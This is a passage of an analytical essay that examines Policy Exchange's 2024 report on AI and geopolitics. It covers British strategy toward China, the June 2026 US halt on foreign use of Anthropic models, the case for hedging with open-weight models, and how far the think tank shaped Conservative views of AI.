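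The paper argued that American tariffs and subsidies were both misdirected. Donald Trump's tariffs of 2018 had no clear objective, it argued, and China fell short of nearly every target in the trade agreement that followed in 2020. Joe Biden's government offered chipmakers $53 billion in subsidies and $24 billion in tax credits. The paper predicted that support on this scale would achieve something, but criticised the programme for making no allowance for allies and giving poorer countries no alternative to Chinese networks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) has since made a similar criticism of American AI policy in Africa, arguing that Washington is racing China to develop the most advanced AI and neglecting the spread of the technology.

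Cost imposition is hard to practise because a government can rarely tell in advance whether a rival will waste its money or invest it well. American restrictions on chip exports pushed China to build up its own chip industry, which is expensive now but may be an asset in ten years. The proposals for Britain are mostly defensive and include no worked example of imposing a cost on China.

### What the report says about AI

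The authors expected AI to make workers more productive, take over routine dealings with customers and speed up research. In politics, it might make civil service reform possible but would spread convincing fake videos. They thought it would affect warfare more than any earlier supporting technology had. It would let drone swarms keep operating under attack, shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, and help armed forces learn about an enemy faster.

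A Policy Exchange paper said that Beijing regards AI as a "strategic golden ticket" to global power, because it expects an army with AI to overwhelm one without it. Military-civil fusion, China's policy of developing civilian and military technology together, makes it hard for foreigners to help one side without helping the other. The paper also said that the government wants machines to make up for China's shrinking workforce. The government already uses facial recognition to control the population, above all in Xinjiang.

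The 2024 report went as far as to say that China treats civilian capacity as identical to military capacity. This better describes Beijing's ambition than its practice, since the report also records many Chinese programmes that have fallen short. The United States has also moved in the same direction. The report saw the distance between Google and the Pentagon as an American weakness, but by April 2026 Bego found Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all pursuing defence contracts. Anthropic had also quarrelled publicly with the Pentagon, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same with its own army.

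The authors believed Britain had strong research and good conditions for start-ups, but too little data and too little foreign investment. The complaint about investment seems to rest on a misreading, because by their own figures domestic investors provide 82% of AI investment in the United States and 87% in China, but less than half in Britain. Most AI investment in Britain therefore comes from abroad. The total may still be too small, but the figures suggest that Britain depends on foreign investors more than it lacks them.

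The report does not mention accidents or loss of control. It discusses what hostile people might do with AI, and mentions artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any standard human task, mainly as a forecast that earlier researchers got wrong. This narrowness is a drawback of the security framing, which treats a technology first as a matter of rivalry between states and only then as one of markets, rights or safety. But the framing does not require quite so narrow a view. *AI power and British strategy*, published the same year by the Council on Geostrategy, another British think tank, also favoured Western leadership, but it described AI as dangerous as well as promising and warned that terrorists could use it to build biological weapons.

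The omission looks more serious now. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor the models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. Such limits don't fit a strategy that aims only to stay ahead of China, because under that strategy slowing down counts as losing.

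### The recommendations

The report makes 17 recommendations. On resilience, it calls for more suppliers of fixed infrastructure, which follows the logic of excluding Huawei, and a new national resilience plan that draws on Ukraine's experience and takes full effect by 2028.

They wanted export controls to cover knowledge as well as goods. Existing controls deal mainly with weapons and items that have both civilian and military uses. They would also restrict what British researchers and companies share with China and Russia, especially in quantum technology and engineering biology. As evidence of leaks, they cited a press report on universities accused of helping to develop the Iranian drones that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities. Partners, particularly in the G7, would be exempt. Britain would design the system early but apply it only with its allies, which is sensible because a buyer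 refused in London could otherwise go to California.

Such controls would do little about AI models that are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Governments can then intervene only at certain chokepoints.

The authors proposed a small forecasting team to practise net assessment, a method of comparing rivals' technology, politics and military doctrine over decades. The team would use secret intelligence, unlike the government's existing foresight programme, which they found too public and too generic. It would cost a few million pounds over three years. This is the only recommendation with a price, and probably the most useful, because the others depend on knowing which technologies Britain should back.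 The authors also wanted a national early warning system that would use AI to find patterns in data, including from the telecoms network. They did not discuss the implications for privacy.

Abroad, Britain would be a "convening power", a state that brings stronger ones together. It would work mainly through the G7, seek joint financing for new technologies and host allied research on British servers. The paper called the second pillar of AUKUS, which covers advanced technologies such as AI, the "litmus test" of whether such partnerships can work.

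### Does the biggest data pool win?

A Policy Exchange paper argued that a captive market of hundreds of millions of people is a great advantage in AI, because AI depends on data. If so, China should lead and Britain could hardly hope to. But the paper's own evidence suggested otherwise. It ranked the United States first in every category of AI, although the country has about a quarter of China's population. It also reported that Singapore, with some six million people, had overtaken Britain in an international ranking, and explained this by calling Singapore an outlier.

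Their premise fits an older kind of AI better. Facial recognition systems improve as they see more faces, and a state that films its citizens can supply them. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, first learn from huge quantities of text, much of which developers in any country can collect from the internet. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. These can be mathematics or coding problems, which require no data about a country's citizens. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, but there was no sudden growth in national data pools that spring to explain it.

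Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives more direct evidence. Better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do, although computing power may still be the most important resource for research. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computing power to train than outsiders had estimated. Kaplan has an interest in crediting the company's ideas, but he can see figures that outsiders have to guess. The finding is mixed for Britain because good researchers matter more than the authors supposed, but so does the money to buy chips.

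China's position also fits poorly with the data premise, because the world's largest pool of data has not put Chinese developers ahead. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these are some months behind the leading American systems. Chinese developers have come this close despite American restrictions on advanced chips. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, describes the emphasis on open models as China's chosen strategy. National data still matters where information is private and scarce, as with medical records, and the National Health Service gives Britain an asset there that the paper underrated.

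### Can Britain rely on American access?

The nuclear comparison suggests that Britain will have access to an ally's technology when it needs it. In early June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI, calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models before release. Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking.

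On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to halt foreign use of Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic had to withdraw them and restored them on 1 July. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, treated the episode as further evidence that companies and users need more stable regulation.

British users are foreign users, so the directive covered them unless it exempted allies, and no such exemption is known. No account has emerged of what British companies or public bodies lost. The immediate damage was probably small, because Anthropic had put Fable on general release only on 9 June and few organisations can have come to depend on it in three days. A similar order a year later, against a model that hospitals or banks used every day, would be much more serious.

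Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, noted in October that the government had still not published the framework, and that it might prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which needs access to advanced models to test them. A domestic American quarrel that had nothing to do with British users may also have contributed to their loss of access. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, a fellow at the libertarian think tank, said that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic".

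Halem and Solarz Hendriks had seen this danger, warning in their conclusion that an American or European breakthrough could leave Britain "hostage to one or the other camp". They argued that Britain should gain leverage by having something its allies need. That makes sense for engineering biology, where European research relies on British laboratories, but it is harder in AI. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, is based in London but owned by an American company.

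### The case against the race

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of essays that challenge the idea of AI as a zero-sum contest, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. The contributors include a former Japanese foreign minister and Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy whose work on nuclear weapons the Policy Exchange report cites, so the criticism comes partly from people with an interest in defence. The objection has force, because a Chinese model that helps a British hospital find a better treatment does not make Britain less safe in the way a new Chinese missile does.

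The race metaphor also draws attention to the most advanced models, where Britain is least likely to win. Bego distinguishes the race to build them from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it, in which smaller countries have a better chance. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open source AI critical for middle powers global standing* argues that a national model would fall behind the leaders within months, and recommends building on open-source models instead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* likewise advises middle powers to ask how they can use the assets they have.

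RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes a programme for this, in which Britain and Canada would jointly fund military applications, buy together, share standards and testing, and exchange skilled staff. It treats safety as a condition of adoption, because people will not accept systems they do not trust, and includes long-term existential risk among the things to test for. Policy Exchange's report left this out. RUSI's *Collaborative AI Governance* adds that a coalition of middle-sized economies could influence global standards without waiting for the US or the EU.

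Treating AI as a security matter can also create some of the hostility it is meant to guard against. Bego warns that countries seeking self-reliance may build incompatible systems, and that close ties between technology companies and armed forces may deepen distrust.

But adoption does not end the rivalry. Richard Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, argued for adoption purely on security grounds in City AM's *UK defence chief*, saying that the side that adopts technology faster will win. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, fears that countries that fail to secure chips and access to models in time will hurriedly accept Chinese-built AI infrastructure and the long-term dependence that comes with it. A country that adopts AI widely also has more to lose if a foreign government cuts off the supply.

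The most useful proposals allow for some continued dependence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes that middle powers pool their resources so that dependence does not become subordination. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* offers four options: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Halem and Solarz Hendriks discussed versions of the first three but gave little attention to hedging, which the events of June 2026 make more attractive.

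For Britain, hedging would mean keeping open-weight models ready in case an American service stopped, and for now the best of these are Chinese. People who wanted Huawei out of the phone network will dislike this idea. They have some reason to, because nobody can yet fully inspect a model for hidden flaws. But the worry about a vendor's continuing access does not apply, because a downloaded model can run on British computers without further contact with its maker.

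## How far Policy Exchange shaped centre-right views of AI

Halem and Solarz Hendriks wanted ministers to judge AI partly by how it would help Britain in its rivalry with China. Some Conservatives now write about AI in much the same way. Policy Exchange may have helped persuade the centre-right to see AI as a contest between states, or it may have put into words a view that Conservatives had already come to for other reasons.

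A paper and a speech can agree without one having caused the other. The table shows what would count for each explanation.

| Evidence | Policy Exchange taught the view | Policy Exchange voiced the view |
|---|---|---|
| People | Its staff and authors took the idea into office | They changed their minds later, along with colleagues who had no link to it |
| Proposals | Ministers adopted ideas that nobody else was offering | Ministers adopted ideas already in circulation |
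| Citations | Politicians credited its papers in speeches and debates | Politicians gave other reasons |
| Timing | The papers came before the shift | The shift came before the papers |

### Sunak's report on undersea cables

Rishi Sunak reached higher office than any other Policy Exchange author. He was a backbencher when the think tank published his report *Undersea Cables*, and prime minister five years later. Sunak (2017) pointed out that cables on the seabed carry about 97% of global communications and some $10 trillion of financial transfers a day, and that satellites could not replace them. He wrote that governments had neglected the cables because private companies own most of them. The cables' routes are public, and those serving Britain come ashore at a few poorly protected sites.

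Sunak used accidents to show what an attacker might do. In December 2006 an earthquake off Taiwan cut six of the seven cables in the Luzon Strait. Hong Kong lost 80% of its communications capacity, and 11 ships needed 49 days to finish the repairs. Britain has more than 30 cables to Europe and America, so Sunak accepted that one or two breaks would do little harm. But he called the threat of coordinated sabotage "existential". He proposed protection zones in which ships could not anchor or trawl, sonar sensors along the cables, spare capacity, a new treaty and more NATO exercises.

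He saw Russia as the enemy and gave it a chapter. None of his eight recommendations concerns China or AI. He did treat a privately owned digital network as a matter of national security, as Halem and Solarz Hendriks later treated AI, but that way of thinking does not amount to a view of AI.

It is also hard to show that the report changed policy. Policy Exchange noted that Stuart Peach, the head of the armed forces, gave a warning about the Russian navy less than two weeks after publication. Armed forces take longer than that to assess an enemy's submarines, so Peach and Sunak were probably responding to the same Russian activity. When the Shetland Islands lost their phone and internet connections in October 2022, Downer (2022) wrote in *The threat to Britain's undersea cables* that events had proved Sunak right. Downer had chaired the think tank that published the report, and although the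 broken cable showed that the warning was sound, it is not evidence that anyone acted on it.

### The China Research Group

Neil O'Brien seems a more promising link. He ran Policy Exchange until 2012, entered Parliament in 2017 and in April 2020 founded the China Research Group of Conservative MPs with Tom Tugendhat, who chaired the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee. The founders said they wanted to encourage debate, not to campaign, according to City AM's *Tory MPs to scrutinise UK’s relationship with China*. About 100 of the 364 Conservative MPs soon subscribed to its newsletter, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure cited in the Washington Free Beacon's *In British Parliament, New Conservative Caucus Looks to Get Tough on China*. Beijing imposed sanctions on both founders in 2021, as the House of Lords Library records.

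The China Research Group included "technology futures" among its subjects, meaning the forces that influence who develops, owns and regulates the "platform technologies" behind future growth. The description covers AI but does not single it out. O'Brien's concern was more commercial. He asked why a Western company should pay for risky research if a Chinese one would copy the results, and accused China of playing "a zero-sum game that is negative for us".

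His career is nevertheless poor evidence that Policy Exchange taught him this. He left before the think tank began working on China, and worked for George Osborne while Osborne was courting Beijing. Balls and Forsyth asked him in *The MP demanding a new approach to China* what had changed his mind, and he answered that the "facts on the ground" had changed. He cited state subsidies, industrial espionage and joint ventures that forced foreign companies to hand over technology. Two months earlier he had backed the government over Huawei while 38 of his colleagues rebelled. Former colleagues at Policy Exchange may have influenced him in private, but he did not credit them.

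The group dissolved in September 2025, according to Wikipedia's *China Research Group*.

### Covid, Hong Kong and Washington

Conservatives with no connection to Policy Exchange became more hawkish on China at the same time as O'Brien. As the group prepared to launch, Forsyth wrote in *Britain’s bid to become China’s best friend in the West is over* that the Covid crisis had turned nearly everyone in the party into a China hawk. He was struck that former aides to Osborne and David Cameron, the architects of the "golden era", had joined.

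SPERI's *Why Sinoscepticism will remake British politics*, from a political economy institute at the University of Sheffield, offers a fuller explanation. It treats the pandemic as the trigger, followed by the security law in Hong Kong and the revolt over Huawei. The deeper cause was that British governments had expected trade to make China freer as well as richer, and by 2020 few people still believed it would. In the party's 2022 leadership contest, Sunak and Liz Truss each tried to sound tougher on China than the other. The article does not mention Policy Exchange, though it is short and has to leave things out.

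Pressure also came from the United States, whose sanctions had given ministers their official reason for removing Huawei. O'Brien expected that pressure to last, predicting that Washington would grow less willing to work with countries that sided with Beijing, whoever won the 2020 election.

Policy Exchange was early on China. Its paper calling for long-term strategic competition appeared in 2018, two years before most of the Conservative Party moved, and John Bew took that thinking into Downing Street and the Integrated Review. This is the best evidence that the think tank changed anyone's views, but it concerns China in general rather than AI. Its main paper on the geopolitics of AI, published in 2024, applied an already accepted view to technology. In it, Halem and Solarz Hendriks wrote that the idea of a long contest with rival states had "obvious cross-partisan consensus".

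Other think tanks were also working on AI. The free-market Adam Smith Institute (2023) published a paper on artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) two years before Policy Exchange did. William Hague, the former Conservative leader and foreign secretary, wrote a foreword for the Council on Geostrategy in 2024, urging Britain to make leadership in AI a national priority. He wrote this before his 2025 foreword for Policy Exchange, so he probably did not get the idea from Policy Exchange.

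### The invitation to Bletchley Park

In November 2023 Sunak's government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and invited China. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not protect the public from AI's risks while excluding one of the leading AI nations (HuffPost UK, *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*). The government also founded the world's first AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and paid for an international scientific report on the risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called Britain a trailblazer in AI safety for this work.

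A government that saw AI only as a race would have had little reason to do any of this. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted the criticism from Sunak's own party. These critics saw AI mainly as a contest. Truss asked Sunak to withdraw China's invitation because Beijing regarded AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security". Her letter, quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, cited the removal of Huawei as the precedent he should have followed. Iain Duncan Smith wanted China kept out because it was not part of the "free world", and The Independent reported his complaint that the government's stance "smells of appeasement".

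There is no known objection from Policy Exchange. Truss's letter suggests that some Conservatives applied the argument about Huawei directly to AI, and Policy Exchange had published little on Huawei.

Sunak had not given up on competition, however. His minister for AI, Jonathan Berry, said in City AM's *UK minister* that Britain would discuss the dangers of AI with China, but that ministers would not want to share advances in the technology "with anybody but our allies". This position is coherent, because two rivals can both want to avoid an accident and can discuss one without sharing their best research. It is harder to maintain in practice, because a useful discussion of how a model might escape control can reveal how the model works.

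The summit therefore does not show that Sunak rejected Policy Exchange's view of China. Personal links to the think tank were a poor guide to who supported inviting China. Sunak had written for Policy Exchange and still issued the invitation, while its loudest critics had not obviously been influenced by the think tank.

### Government in the Age of Superintelligence

Policy Exchange's next large paper on AI, *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, was mainly about the British state. In it, de Minckwitz (2025) warned that government was built for a slower age and that "incrementalism is no longer enough". He had worked in Downing Street and been chief of staff to Oliver Dowden, the minister who announced the removal of Huawei, according to Policy Exchange's *Ed de Minckwitz*.

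City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department* set out the main proposals of the 107-page report:

- **An Office for Superintelligence**, modelled on the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that checks the government's finances. It would advise public bodies and audit how well prepared they are.
- **An AI minister in every department.** Together these ministers would form a "superintelligence council" and write rolling five-year and ten-year plans.
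- **Compulsory AI training for senior officials**, with a separate route for people who want a career in advanced technology.

*Can AI do it better?*, the article that launched the project, gives the clearest account of the thinking behind it. De Minckwitz wrote that the civil service had grown from 384,000 people in June 2016 to 514,000 in December 2024 because departments found it easier to hire staff than to buy new systems. He thought 250,000 people with good technology could do far more by 2030. That would mean cutting the workforce by about half in five years, and he gave no breakdown of which jobs would go. He expected critics to say that services would collapse or that AI was overblown, and replied that they had missed the point. This reply does little to address the risk to people who rely on those services, such as benefit claimants.

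China is almost absent from this argument. Policy Exchange warns in its summary that Britain could fall behind "both economically and geopolitically" but does not name a rival. In the article, de Minckwitz compared Britain with Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates, Denmark and Finland, which he admired for using AI in government. He still wrote of a competition between countries, but one that the fastest adopters of AI would win. That is closer to the case for deployment than to the strategy Halem and Solarz Hendriks had proposed a year earlier.

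Safety gets little more attention. None of the proposals City AM described would test dangerous models or keep control of them, and the article mentions only that officials will need skills in the "ethical oversight of algorithms". De Minckwitz expected superintelligent systems to be working across government within five to ten years. Anyone who believes that should ask what happens if such a system does something its operators did not intend. An auditor of readiness could examine this, but only if ministers assigned it the task.

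Hague, Dowden and the former cabinet secretary Simon Case endorsed the report, as did Kanishka Narayan, a Labour MP who later became minister for AI. By October he was speaking in that role at Imperial College London (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*), though there is no sign so far that he has created an Office for Superintelligence. City AM reported that the proposals built on recommendations by Matt Clifford, an AI adviser to Downing Street, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that the Conservatives had already promised in their 2024 manifesto to double digital and AI expertise in the civil service.

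De Minckwitz went from government to the think tank, which is a reminder that ideas travel in that direction as well.

### What Conservatives say in 2026

The Conservatives' 2024 manifesto combined a light touch on innovation with a claim to lead the world on safety, according to The Loop's *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*. Kemi Badenoch, the party's leader since that November, has emphasised growth. In July 2026 she told a conference in Westminster that Britain must not "overregulate to the point where the companies don't even come here". She complained that industrial energy cost four times as much as in the United States, which would keep data centres away. "The cat's out of the bag. We can't control it," she said (Koopman 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). She may only have meant that no government can stop the technology, but her remark is still far from the approach of Sunak,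 who founded an institute to find out how far AI could be controlled.

Rivalry between states is more prominent on ConservativeHome, a website for party members. Ormston, a former local election candidate, wrote there that China was investing in AI "at a scale that should alarm any serious Western government", then attacked Labour's record on growth. In June 2026 Balayev, a former candidate for mayor of London, called AI a question of "economic power, military capability and geopolitical influence". That could have come from Policy Exchange's 2024 report, but Balayev did not mention the think tank and drew a different conclusion.

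Balayev thought Britain could not win the AI race, since American private investment in AI reached $109 billion in 2024 against Britain's $4.5 billion. He wanted Britain to write the rules instead. He argued that independent testing of the most advanced models should become an international norm, and that the AI Security Institute gave Britain a head start because leading developers already worked with it. He valued testing more for the influence it brings than for the accidents it might prevent. Still, his article links competition with safety in a way that neither of Policy Exchange's two main papers on AI did, and he presented this as "distinctly conservative".

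These are two party activists and one leader, so they cannot represent the whole centre-right. A count of how often MPs have cited Policy Exchange on AI would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one. Policy Exchange appears to have published little on the subject recently, and no 2026 paper from it on AI and China has turned up.

Labour ministers use the language of the contest as readily as Conservatives do. In July 2026, as Andy Burnham's government took office, Narayan, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, warned that countries had little time left to choose whether to "shape AI or get shaped by it". The same month, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) urged the incoming prime minister to build the national strengths and alliances that give a middle power leverage. Halem and Solarz Hendriks had recommended much the same in 2024,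 but by 2026 it was no longer a particularly Conservative idea.
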